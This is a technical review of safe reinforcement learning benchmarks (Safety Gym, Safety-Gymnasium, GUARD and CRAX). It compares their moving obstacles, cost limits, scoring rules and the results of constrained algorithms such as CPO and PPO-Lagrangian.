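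SG6 takes much less computation than the full set of 18 environments. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps per run and Doggo for 100 million, so one run in each environment takes 150 million steps for SG6 and 720 million for all 18.

Gremlins are also easier to predict than the obstacles in Jam, which change speed and direction at random. By default, a gremlin travels around a circle with a radius of 0.3. *CAL* (zifanwu, 2024) includes a modified copy of the code, in which the rule for this motion sets each gremlin's target position from the sine and cosine of the simulation clock. All gremlins therefore circle in step and complete a lap about every 6.3 seconds of simulated time.

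The robot's simulated lidar measures how close the nearest gremlin is in each of 16 directions, but not its speed or heading. Ray and colleagues used feedforward networks, which don't remember earlier observations. If such a network receives only the current readings, it can learn to keep its distance from gremlins but cannot detect their direction of movement. A low cost in Button is therefore weak evidence that an agent can anticipate movement. An agent with memory could work out a gremlin's direction from successive readings.

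The total cost also mixes gremlins with hazards and wrong buttons. An agent could touch gremlins on 20 steps per episode and still meet a limit of 25. The simulator reports a separate cost for each kind of object, so researchers can publish the gremlin cost on its own, but Ray and colleagues set a single limit on the total.

An environment's name does not guarantee that it contains gremlins, the moving obstacles. Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym*, an index entry with a copy of the project's README, lists the code as archived, with no updates expected. Other researchers have since changed it. In the copy that zifanwu published, Button2 has 11 hazards and no gremlins. According to that copy's README, the project adopted another group's version of the environments to speed up training, and tested tasks including PointButton2 and CarButton2. Scores from this version do not measure how well agents avoid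 moving obstacles, although the environments have the same names as in the original suite.

### A limit of 25 unsafe steps

Ray and colleagues set the cost limit d to 25 in all their experiments and discount neither rewards nor costs. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the limit allows unsafe behaviour on an average of 2.5% of steps.

The suite does not set a limit. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) kept the limit of 25 and the 10 million training steps, but tested on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, neither of which has gremlins. In experiments included in Achiam's thesis, the limit is 25 for PointGoal1, 50 for CarButton1 and 200 for DoggoButton1, where the robot can therefore be unsafe on a fifth of its steps.

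The protocol measures the average return, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate over every step of training. A run of 10 million steps at the target cost rate of 0.025 contains 250,000 unsafe steps.

Ray and colleagues call their choice of the cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They prefer it to the total cost because it can be compared across runs of different lengths. They also prefer it to a measure that counts only cost above the limit, because every unsafe step carries some risk.

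Ray and colleagues concede that a long run can average away a bad start, and this effect can be large. Suppose an agent's cost per episode is 100 for its first million steps and 10 after that. After 2 million steps its cost rate is 0.055, more than twice the target. After 10 million steps it is 0.019, which looks safe, even though the agent learned in the same way and the early accidents still happened. Readers therefore also need the curve of cost over time, which they plot.

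Under Safety Gym's ranking rule, any agent that meets the cost limit beats any agent that does not. If two agents both meet it after equally long training, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. The rule does not rank them if one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate.

Under the first part of the rule, which is strict, a robot that stands still and earns nothing ranks above one that reaches many targets with an average cost of 26. The second part rewards an agent for having a lower cost than the limit requires. This is slightly at odds with the paper's other argument that once a system meets its safety requirement, lowering the cost further no longer makes it meaningfully safer.

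### Scores relative to an agent that ignores safety

Returns and costs differ greatly between environments, so Ray and colleagues compare them with the results of plain PPO:

**normalised return = return / PPO's return**

**normalised violation = max(0, cost − d) / max(0.000001, PPO's cost − d)**

**normalised cost rate = cost rate / PPO's cost rate**

The violation is 0 for any agent within the limit and 1 for an agent that exceeds it by as much as PPO does. The tiny number in the denominator prevents division by zero or a negative number if PPO meets the limit.

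In PointGoal1, PPO has a return of 25.2, a cost of 53.1 and a cost rate of 0.063, according to the reference scores in zifanwu's copy of the code. An agent with a return of 15, a cost of 35 and a cost rate of 0.04 would have these scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 15 / 25.2 | 0.60 |
| Violation | (35 − 25) / (53.1 − 25) | 0.36 |
| Cost rate | 0.04 / 0.063 | 0.63 |

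The violation score is very sensitive in environments where PPO only just exceeds the limit. PPO's cost is 29.96 in DoggoPush1 and 311.9 in DoggoButton2. An agent that exceeds the limit by 10 steps gets a violation score of 2.02 in DoggoPush1 and 0.03 in DoggoButton2. The same excess counts almost 60 times as much in DoggoPush1, where it alone would raise the average over all 18 environments by 0.11.

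### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO, which both ignore the cost, a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO. The table shows the normalised averages at the end of training over the 18 constrained environments, with three seeds for each:

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
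| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but it did so by breaking the limit. Its violation was about half that of TRPO, the unconstrained algorithm it builds on. Under the ranking rule, CPO ranks below both Lagrangian methods, whose violations were close to zero. Even an agent exactly at the limit can be expected to have a small positive average violation, because the formula counts random deviations above the limit and ignores those below it.

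The cost rates show the same pattern. Under the reference scores, a run exactly at the limit, with a cost rate of 0.025 in every environment, would have an average normalised cost rate of 0.25. The Lagrangian methods scored 0.245 and 0.265, so on average they kept roughly to the limit over all of training. CPO, at 0.646, was far above it.

An agent that keeps to the limit still takes a great many unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms like these, which learn only from recent experience, must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. They expected more progress from methods that store old experience or learn a model of the world.

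The averages also hide large differences between the robots. In this table, each cell gives the return and then the violation:

| Method | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 1.005; 0.353 | 0.794; 0.361 | 0.552; 1.065 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565; 0.014 | 0.374; 0.022 | 0.054; 0.019 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348; 0.054 | 0.373; 0.004 | 0.0; 0.021 |

With Doggo, the Lagrangian methods stayed near the limit but made almost no progress on the tasks. Unconstrained algorithms learned to walk and reach targets with the same robot, so the difficulty was learning to walk safely. The winning methods therefore hardly did the task in a third of the environments that make up the overall average.

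Doggo also accounts for much of CPO's average violation, which the sensitive score in DoggoPush1 may have inflated. Without Doggo, the average falls from 0.593 to 0.357, still at least ten times that of either Lagrangian method. The gap appears with all three robots, so neither Doggo nor a few unlucky runs can explain the ranking.

### Why CPO's ranking reversed

In the 2017 experiments, CPO held the cost on Point Gather near its limit, and the Lagrangian method often corrected too little or too much. Ray and colleagues write that their results contradict this, and OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the release announcement, describes them as "overturning a previous result in the field". Achiam was an author of both papers, so a bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation. The two experiments differed in many ways:

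| | CPO paper (2017) | Safety Gym (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Gather and running in a circle | Goal, Button and Push |
| Episode length | 15 to 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Steps per update | 50,000 or 100,000 | 30,000 or 60,000 |
| Hidden layers of the policy network | 64 and 32 units | 256 and 256 units |
| Cost shaping for CPO | In four of five tasks | None |
| Tuning | Same main settings for all algorithms | By hand for each class of algorithm |

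There are really two results to explain: CPO missed the limit, and the Lagrangian methods met it.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than those used in earlier tests of CPO. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) attributes the failure specifically to errors in estimating the gradients and the Hessian H in CPO's update. Both estimates come from the latest batch of episodes. In Safety Gym, a batch for Point or Car contains only 30 episodes, compared with about 3,300 in the original Point Gather. CPO also exceeded its limit in the 2022 version of Point Gather, which also used 30 episodes per batch. But the humanoid task in the 2017 paper had only about 50 full-length episodes per batch, so CPO had been tested with small batches before.

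The larger network may have made the estimates harder to make. It has 65,536 connections between its two hidden layers, 32 times as many as the 2017 network. Ray and colleagues did not run CPO with the smaller network, so this explanation is a guess.

The Safety Gym experiments left out cost shaping, the extra safety margin from 2017 that penalised the robot for being close to danger. This may have raised CPO's cost in Safety Gym, but it cannot be the only cause, because CPO kept to the limit on Point Gather without cost shaping.

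These errors probably did more damage because CPO recalculates its multiplier from scratch at each update, so past misses do not raise it. If every update left the cost 15 steps higher than predicted, CPO would keep aiming for 25 and ending up near 40. A Lagrangian multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above 25, so it can eventually make up for a constant error of this kind. This would explain why the Lagrangian methods met the limit even though, as Ray and colleagues note, they also suffer from approximation errors.

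Better tuning may explain part of the Lagrangian methods' success. For the 2017 comparison, Achiam reports trying only two learning rates for the multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and using the faster one. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand, and caution that their results do not show the best performance each algorithm can reach. A better-tuned CPO might have come closer to the limit.

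The higher limit also helps a Lagrangian method. On Point Gather, the multiplier could fall by at most 0.001 per round. With a limit of 25 and the same rule, it can fall by up to 0.25, so the method corrects an overly cautious policy much faster.

A later experiment found weaknesses in both approaches. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) compared CPO with the two Lagrangian methods on three Safety Gym tasks and two of the circle tasks from the CPO paper, using the same networks for all algorithms. CPO had the highest return on PointGoal and on the circle task with the point robot, but again broke its limits. On the circle tasks, the Lagrangian methods adjusted their multipliers slowly and unstably. They were too cautious with the point robot and took a long time to bring the cost down with the four-legged one, so the 2017 criticism of Lagrangian methods still held on those tasks.

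Lagrangian methods can also exceed the limit while the multiplier is still adjusting. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises that physical systems often need separate safeguards during training and in use.

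## Safety-Gymnasium, GUARD and CRAX: the suites that followed

Three later suites build on Safety Gym but differ in their moving obstacles. Safety-Gymnasium keeps the gremlins in its Button tasks but adds many tasks without them. GUARD introduces "ghosts", which move towards the robot. CRAX, the newest and by far the fastest, has no moving obstacles.

### Safety-Gymnasium: Safety Gym on a maintained simulator

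Safety Gym runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo through the Python package mujoco-py. The developers of mujoco-py stopped updating it after 2021, and it works only with particular compiler versions, so Safety Gym became difficult to install. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced mujoco-py with a direct connection to MuJoCo. The new suite's documentation page, *Safe Navigation*, calls Safety Gym "widely used but unmaintained".

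Ji and colleagues kept the robots Point, Car and Doggo but changed the physical parameters of Point and Car because both oscillated too much while running. They added Racecar, which steers with its front wheels like a real car, and the four-legged Ant. Agents can also receive colour and depth images from a more realistic camera view.

The Goal, Button and Push tasks remain. Among the new ones, Circle rewards the robot for moving around a circle that lies partly outside the permitted zone. Velocity, which has no obstacles, rewards it for running forwards but adds 1 to the cost at every step above a speed limit. Other environments split control of one body among several agents, or limit the finger joints of a robotic hand that throws a ball.

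Gremlins appear only in Button. BuildingButton, a camera-based version set on a construction site, also has other robots to avoid, but it is not among the 54 tasks for which Ji and colleagues tabulate results.

The old task names survive, so it is tempting to carry scores over from Safety Gym. The results for PPO, which ignores the cost, allow a rough check:

| Task | PPO's cost in Safety Gym | PPO's cost in Safety-Gymnasium |
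|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 53.1 | 48.2 |
| DoggoPush1 | 30.0 | 32.7 |
| DoggoButton2 | 311.9 | 194.6 |

The costs are close in two tasks, but in DoggoButton2, which has gremlins, the new cost is 38% lower. Ji and colleagues list the same value, 32.70, for DoggoPush1 and DoggoPush2, although DoggoPush2 should be harder, so one of the entries may be a copying error. The simulator, the PPO code and the training settings all differ, so the table cannot show which of them caused the gap. Because of this gap, a new result in Safety-Gymnasium needs baselines from the same suite.

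Results also depend on how the algorithm is implemented. Ji and colleagues compared their own implementations with older ones at a cost limit of 25. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost exceeded the limit with their code (1.50 times the limit) but not with OpenAI's (0.77 times).

### Why Button is harder than Goal

Ji and colleagues tested PPO and eight constrained algorithms on the single-agent tasks. The speed limits were fairly easy to meet. Across those tasks, PPO-Lagrangian incurred 98% less cost than PPO and earned 45% less reward.

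The Button tasks went much worse. The next table takes the highest return among the constrained algorithms that stayed within the limit, and divides it by PPO's return on the same task:

| Robot | Goal, level 1 (no moving obstacles) | Button, level 1 (with gremlins) |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 72% | Below 0% |
| Car | 57% | 1% |
| Racecar | 119% | No algorithm met the limit |
| Ant | 29% | 10% |
| Doggo | 30% | 2% |

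In Goal, a robot can stay within the limit and still do a useful share of the task. With Racecar, its return is higher than PPO's, though PPO probably learned that task poorly. In Button, almost every algorithm either exceeded the limit or achieved very little. The best result within the limit across all ten Button tasks was 17% of PPO's return, for the Point robot at level 2.

The difference can't all be attributed to the gremlins, because Button also has hazards and wrong buttons, and its cost limit of 25 is stricter relative to the cost an unconstrained agent incurs. The Point robot trained with PPO has a cost of 151 in Button and 48 in Goal, so meeting the limit requires an 83% reduction in Button and a 48% reduction in Goal. To isolate the effect of movement, researchers would have to rerun Button with stationary gremlins.

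### GUARD: obstacles that approach the robot

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, extended Safety Gym with more robots and a different kind of moving obstacle. Their experiments use nine robots: Point, a swimmer, an ant, a walker, a humanoid, a one-legged hopper, arms with three and six joints, and a drone. There are four tasks:

| Task | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|
| Goal | Reach a series of positions |
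| Push | Push a ball, which can roll away, to a series of positions |
| Chase | Stay close to targets that move away from it |
| Defense | Keep moving targets out of a protected circle |

The moving targets in Chase and Defense are part of the task, and touching them is not a safety violation. The objects and areas that the robot must avoid in GUARD can include Safety Gym's obstacles, floating hazards for robots that move in three dimensions, and ghosts. A ghost can be a solid object or an area that the robot can enter, and contact with either kind adds to the cost.

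Zhao and colleagues give the rule for a ghost's movement. While it is more than a distance r₁ from the robot,

**velocity of the ghost = v₁ · (position of the robot − position of the ghost)**

where v₁ is a constant that the user sets. Within r₁, the ghost stops. If it strays too far from the centre of the arena, it heads back towards the centre instead.

A ghost therefore slows as it approaches. If the robot stands still, the distance between them shrinks in proportion to e^(−v₁t). With v₁ = 0.1 per second, a ghost that starts 2 units away needs about 7 seconds to come within 1 unit and another 7 to come within 0.5, provided r₁ is less than 0.5. If r₁ is larger than the distance at which the two touch, a ghost can never reach a robot that stands still, so any contact results from the robot's own movement.

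Ghosts are also easier to predict than gremlins or the obstacles in Jam. Inside the arena, a ghost either heads straight for the robot or stays still, so an agent without memory can predict its next move from its current position, which is not possible with a gremlin. Ghosts mainly test whether a robot can get past something that follows it.

### What GUARD's experiments found

The four tasks, nine robots and two obstacle types (eight hazards or eight ghosts) combine to make 72 environments. Zhao and colleagues report results for 45 of them: all 36 with hazards and the nine Goal environments with ghosts. They report no results for pushing, chasing or defending among ghosts.

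They compared eight algorithms, all built on TRPO so that they would differ mainly in how they handle safety. The group consists of plain TRPO and seven constrained methods:

- CPO, and a variant called PCPO that first improves the reward and then moves the policy back towards the limit
- TRPO-Lagrangian, and TRPO-FAC, which uses a neural network to choose a separate multiplier for each state
- TRPO-IPO, which uses the logarithmic barrier from IPO
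- a safety layer and an "unrolling" safety layer (USL), which both correct an unsafe action before the robot takes it

Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero. Only one of the 315 results for the constrained methods has an average cost of zero. The safety layer achieved it with the drone in Defense, where it also had the lowest return of any method.

A limit of zero also changes how some of the algorithms work. The cost can never be below zero, so a Lagrangian multiplier can rise but never fall, and the agent keeps getting more cautious. This may partly explain why the Lagrangian methods had low costs and often low returns. IPO has a worse problem, because its barrier is defined only for costs below the limit, and no cost can be below zero. Zhao and colleagues rate TRPO-IPO the weakest of the Lagrangian-type methods, but this result is weak evidence of how IPO performs with a limit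 above zero.

The table shows the return and then the cost per episode for two robots in Goal:

| Algorithm | Point, hazards | Point, ghosts | Ant, hazards | Ant, ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 26.2; 7.5 | 26.0; 6.8 | 59.4; 8.0 | 59.7; 10.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.5; 2.5 | 26.3; 2.1 | 35.0; 2.8 | 28.6; 3.0 |
| CPO | 25.9; 3.2 | 26.5; 2.6 | 60.2; 8.1 | 56.3; 9.9 |
| Safety layer | 19.1; 3.5 | 16.7; 4.1 | 24.1; 46.0 | 30.7; 41.2 |

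With the simple Point robot, CPO and the Lagrangian method both reduce the cost by more than half and lose almost no reward. With the ant, CPO behaves much like plain TRPO, while the Lagrangian method keeps the cost low but loses about half the reward. The Safety Gym experiments of 2019 showed the same contrast. The safety layer makes the ant far less safe than no protection. It assumes the cost changes linearly with the action, which Zhao and colleagues explain is a poor approximation for a robot with complicated movements.

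GUARD also reports that replacing hazards with ghosts significantly raised TRPO's cost for every robot, but in its final figures the cost fell for Point and hardly changed for the walker (9.8 to 9.9) or the drone (1.7 in both cases). With only two seeds per result, such small differences are not meaningful. The arms had the largest increases, from 15.0 to 49.0 with six joints and from 23.9 to 35.7 with three. But the three-joint arm's return also rose, from 19.9 to 94.7, and it is hard to see why obstacles that move toward an arm would help it reach its goals. The two environments may differ in some other way, or the training runs may have been very uneven.

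For TRPO-Lagrangian, the cost was lower with ghosts than with hazards for six of the nine robots, possibly because obstacles that follow the robot leave the way ahead clearer than stationary ones do. A ghost is therefore not necessarily harder to avoid than a hazard, and movement alone is a poor measure of a test's difficulty.

### CRAX: a faster suite without moving obstacles

Simulation on ordinary processors is slow, which is a practical obstacle to good experiments. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove this obstacle by running both the simulated world and the training on a graphics processor, which can simulate thousands of copies of a task at once.

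On three tasks that exist in both suites, Safety-Gymnasium was faster than CRAX when only a few copies of a task ran at once, but it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second as copies were added. CRAX reached about 340,000 with a humanoid and about a million with the other two robots. Its peak speeds were 25 to 180 times those of Safety-Gymnasium. The full evaluation took Tomilin and colleagues two weeks on a single H100 chip, and they estimate that it would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

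The suite has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty:

| Task | What adds to the cost | Change at higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Touching or entering hazards | More solid hazards |
| Push | Touching or entering hazards | The goal for the block moves |
| Circle | Leaving the arena or entering a hazard | Smaller arena, up to two hazards |
| Velocity | Exceeding a speed limit | Lower limit |
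| Height | Rising above a set height | Lower ceiling |
| Pathway | Stepping into hazard zones, or falling | Zones closer together |
| Lift | Touching the floor with certain feet | More restricted feet |
| Reach | Moving an arm through a hazard | More hazards |

Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity come from Safety-Gymnasium, and the other four are new. Tomilin and colleagues left out Button and its gremlins. The only thing that moves on its own is the goal in Push, at levels 2 and 3. The robot has to anticipate where the goal will be when the block arrives, so if it predicts badly, it loses reward but does not crash.

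### Which algorithms stayed under the limit

Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm for 500 million steps with ten seeds and called a policy safe if its average cost was below 25. Episodes last 200 steps in Reach and 2,000 in Push. If each unsafe step added 1 to the cost, a limit of 25 would allow unsafe behaviour on 12.5% of steps in Reach and 1.25% in Push. In some tasks the cost also depends on how deep the robot is inside a hazard, so a cost of 25 does not always mean 25 unsafe steps.

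The table gives the number of tasks, out of eight, on which each algorithm stayed under the limit:

| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the multiplier by Stooke and colleagues' rule | 8 | 4 | 7 |
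| PPOSauté | Shows the agent how much of its cost budget is left | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalises cost above the limit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each policy update | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| CRPO | Switches between improving reward and reducing cost | 6 | 5 | 3 |

PPOPID was the only algorithm under the limit on every task at level 1, and PPOLag was the only one at levels 2 and 3. Counting passes, however, gives small and large failures equal weight. PPOLag's only failure at level 1 was a cost of 25.3 in Circle, and PPOPID's four failures at level 2 were between 25.2 and 26.5. PPOSauté's failures were much larger, with costs of up to 480.

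A count of passes also doesn't show how little a safe robot may do. In Goal at level 3, PPOLag and P3O both stayed under the limit, but PPOLag had a return of 7.0 and P3O had 56.0. In Lift at level 3, every algorithm under the limit had a return of 0.1 or less, so none of them learned to walk in the required way. Plain PPO met the limit in Height and Pathway at level 1, so passing either task at that level is no evidence that an algorithm's safety mechanism works.

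Tomilin and colleagues consider P3O and FOCOPS the strongest methods overall because they most often had the highest return among the safe policies. This ranking depends on a setting unrelated to safety, the "clip" value that limits how much each update can change the policy in PPO-based methods. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, the returns of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O in Push rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, while their costs stayed near 25. All three overtook FOCOPS, which had a return of about 50. If the main experiment had used the lower value, FOCOPS might not have come out ahead on this task.

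Their results during training matter more for safe exploration than their final results. In Velocity with the humanoid, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O all finished under the cost limit but exceeded it earlier in training. P3O had the highest average learning efficiency of the four methods compared, but it also had the most excess cost on nearly every task where limits were broken.

### Why ten seeds

To decide how many runs they needed, Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm on the eight level 1 tasks with 20 seeds and calculated how precise the results would have been with fewer. They measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the average score:

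| Seeds | Typical uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±90% |
| 3 | ±40% |
| 5 | ±22% |

In CRAX, each further seed reduces the uncertainty by less, and ten seeds still leave about ±30% on the hardest tasks and ±5% on the easiest. GUARD's results come from two seeds and the 2019 Safety Gym results from three. CRAX has different tasks, so its percentages do not apply exactly to those suites, but they are a good reason to distrust small differences in either set of results.

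A narrow interval from a few runs can also be misleading. In Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, which a reader could not have known from those three runs alone.

### One name, several tasks

Most people would assume that "the Point robot in the Goal task" is the same test everywhere. The results of algorithms that ignore the cost show otherwise:

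| Suite | Hazards | Algorithm | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, level 1 | 8 | PPO | 25.2 | 53.1 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, level 1 | 8 | PPO | 26.3 | 48.2 |
| GUARD | 8 | TRPO | 26.2 | 7.5 |
| CRAX, level 1 | 12 | PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 |

GUARD has as many hazards as Safety Gym and yields almost the same return, but only about a seventh of the cost. An agent that ignores safety would easily stay under a cost limit of 25 in GUARD, but in CRAX it incurs four times the permitted cost. Tomilin and colleagues warn that their scores in Goal and Push are not comparable with published results from Safety-Gymnasium.

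CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium have been compared on a closely matched task in which an ant runs under a speed limit. With PPO-Lagrangian, both versions reached a return of about 3,000 and a cost that hovered around 25. Learning speeds differed even though the task has no obstacles, with CRAX taking about 1 million steps to reach these results and Safety-Gymnasium about 1.9 million.

The suites' names are also easy to confuse. "Safety Gym" and "Safety-Gymnasium" differ by a few letters, and the CRAX paper writes the second both with and without the hyphen. An appendix to the GUARD paper calls its suite "Advanced Safety Gym". The CRAX paper also lists an episode length for a Button task, although Button is not among its eight tasks, so a reader who searches the paper for "Button" could wrongly conclude that CRAX includes the task and its gremlins.

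The full identifier of an environment usually shows which suite it comes from. Safety Gym identifiers begin with "Safexp", as in Safexp-PointGoal1-v0, while Safety-Gymnasium identifiers begin with "Safety", as in SafetyPointGoal1-v0. The digit after the task gives the level, which determines the number of obstacles, and the ending (v0 or v1) gives the version of the environment. If a paper gives only "PointGoal" and cites one of the suites, readers can check its code for the name and version of the installed package. They can also check whether anyone has edited the environments, as in the modified copy of Safety Gym whose Button2 has no gremlins.

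### How much of the evidence concerns moving obstacles

Tomilin and colleagues call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous control. Spoor and colleagues used it in their 2025 study of Lagrangian methods. Its contents therefore strongly influence what current research can show.

The table sorts the environments in the three papers' main results by what the agent has to avoid:

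| Suite | Moving obstacles | Stationary obstacles or boundaries | Limits on speed, height or footing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 10 | 30 | 14 | 54 |
| GUARD | 9 | 36 | 0 | 45 |
| CRAX | 0 | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| All three | 19 (15%) | 81 (66%) | 23 (19%) | 123 |

In Safety Gym, gremlins appear in a third of the environments with safety requirements. The share is about a fifth in the results for Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD, and zero in CRAX. These figures cover only the suites' own papers. Later studies usually pick a few tasks, so their share can range from none to all, depending on whether they include Button.

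Even the 19 environments with moving obstacles vary little. Ten have gremlins that circle on the spot, and nine have ghosts that head for the robot. None has obstacles like Jam's, which wander through the room and change direction at random. An algorithm could do well in all three suites without having to predict where such an obstacle will go next.

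## Why results from different papers disagree, and what can still be compared

Even within one suite, the same algorithm can get very different results. Three recent papers used PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline on Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task with the Point robot. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) introduced a method that lets users change the cost limit after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) trained agents to work out what is unsafe from comparisons between pairs of runs. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) looked for policies that never have an accident.

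| PPO-Lagrangian as tested by | Level | Cost limit | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moghimi and Ávila Pires | 1 | 25 | 16.0 | 21.1 |
| Moghimi and Ávila Pires | 2 | 25 | 1.3 | 24.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Not stated | 20 | 23.5 | 20.7 |
| Wagner and colleagues | 2 | 0 | 2.8 | 42 |

Li and colleagues set a stricter limit than Moghimi and Ávila Pires, yet their robot earned more reward. Wagner and colleagues set the strictest limit and got the highest cost. These results could all be correct, because the papers differ in their limits, code, tuning and measurements.

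### The limit can decide which method wins

Researchers normally have to train a new policy for every cost limit. In Moghimi and Ávila Pires's method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), the limit is an input to the policy. The agent observes a running total that starts at minus the limit and rises with every cost, which shows how much of the limit is left. Each training episode starts with a random limit between 0 and 30, so one trained policy can handle any limit in that range.

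A budget in UCP is stricter than the usual limit on average cost, which lets a cheap episode make up for an expensive one. UCP instead aims for

**E[max(0, C − b)] ≤ 0**

where C is the undiscounted cost of an episode and b is the budget. The term inside the average is never negative, so the condition holds only if practically every episode stays within the budget. UCP doesn't fully achieve this. With a budget of 25 on PointGoal1, it went over in 7.7% of episodes, but its average cost was only 12.0.

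Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained a plain Lagrangian method with the same kind of neural networks and the usual limit on average cost. They retrained it for each limit. These are the results on PointGoal1, with the return first and then the cost:

| Limit or budget | UCP | Plain Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6; 1.9 | −0.6; 8.2 |
| 5 | 22.7; 2.4 | 26.8; 4.2 |
| 15 | 24.4; 7.3 | 27.9; 17.2 |
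| 25 | 25.4; 12.0 | 28.5; 26.2 |

At a limit of 0, UCP is far ahead. At 5, both methods stay within the limit and the plain method earns 18% more. Which method someone recommends could therefore reasonably depend on which limit they tested.

The plain method also had a higher cost with a limit of 0 than with a limit of 5. One likely reason is that at a limit of 0 the multiplier can only rise, as in GUARD's experiments. Moghimi and Ávila Pires avoid this in UCP by tolerating a tiny violation, which lets the multiplier come down again. On CarGoal1 with a limit of 0, UCP had a return of 13.3 with no tolerance and 28.4 with a tolerance of 0.0001, while the cost rose only from 0.8 to 1.8. A paper could easily leave out such a small tolerance, which would make its results hard to reproduce.

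How much the limit matters depends on the task. This table shows UCP with the Point robot at level 1:

| Task | Return at budget 0 | Return at budget 25 | Cost at budget 0 | Cost at budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 50.8 | 51.4 | 0.2 | 14.6 |
| Push | 13.5 | 15.6 | 1.9 | 10.4 |
| Goal | 20.6 | 25.4 | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| Button | 1.4 | 13.4 | 2.4 | 15.7 |

A difference in limits would hardly affect a comparison of UCP's returns in Circle, but in Button, the task with gremlins, it changes the return almost tenfold.

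Li and colleagues raise the limit for harder tasks, to 35 in Push and 40 in Button. They argue that a single limit would be too loose for easy tasks or impossible to meet in hard ones. To check this, they repeated the experiment with a limit of 20 for every task. PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 4.77 to 1.81 in Push and from 8.96 to 2.62 in Button, and they conclude that the methods became indistinguishable.

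The lower limit also changed how their own method compared with PPO-Lagrangian. In Push, it earned 67% of PPO-Lagrangian's return at the higher limit and 98% at 20. In Button, the share fell from 97% to 68%. They give no error ranges for the runs at 20, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

These poor results in Push and Button were probably due to the algorithms, not to a limit of 20 being too strict. UCP earned 15.6 in Push and 13.4 in Button at level 1, and 6.3 and 9.2 at level 2, always with an average cost below 16. Li and colleagues don't say which level they used, but UCP did much better than their agents on both. If researchers set limits by what current algorithms can manage, they may never notice that a better algorithm could meet a stricter limit. But a limit at which every method earns almost nothing does little to help them choose between methods.

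Wagner and colleagues object to any limit above zero when an accident would be a catastrophe, because even one catastrophe is unacceptable. They also tried a limit of 15 for the baselines. The robots became much less safe on the easier tasks while earning little extra reward, and clearly less safe on the harder tasks while earning modestly more.

### Two robots with the same average cost

Suppose two robots each drive 100 episodes of 1,000 steps and earn 20 points in every episode. The first clips the edges of hazards five times in each of 80 episodes, for five steps each time, and avoids hazards in the other 20. The second avoids hazards in 90 episodes but gets stuck in one for 200 steps in each of the other ten. Both have a total cost of 2,000, or 20 per episode.

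| Measure | Robot that clips hazards | Robot that gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 20 | 20 |
| Episodes with any unsafe step | 80% | **10%** |
| Safety probability | 20% | **90%** |
| Safe reward | 4 | **18** |
| Episodes with a cost above 25 | **0%** | 10% |
| Most unsafe steps in a row | **5** | 200 |

Safety probability and safe reward come from Wagner and colleagues. Safety probability is the share of episodes with zero cost. If only collisions add to the cost, this equals 100% minus the crash rate. Safe reward is the average return over all episodes, counting each unsafe episode's return as zero.

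Which robot is safer depends on the hazard. If any contact destroys the robot, the one that gets stuck is much safer, because it avoids contact in nine episodes out of ten. If the hazard is a hot surface that the robot can cross quickly without damage, the robot that clips the edges is safer, and the number of unsafe steps in a row is the most useful measure. Average cost suits harm that adds up, such as wear on a part.

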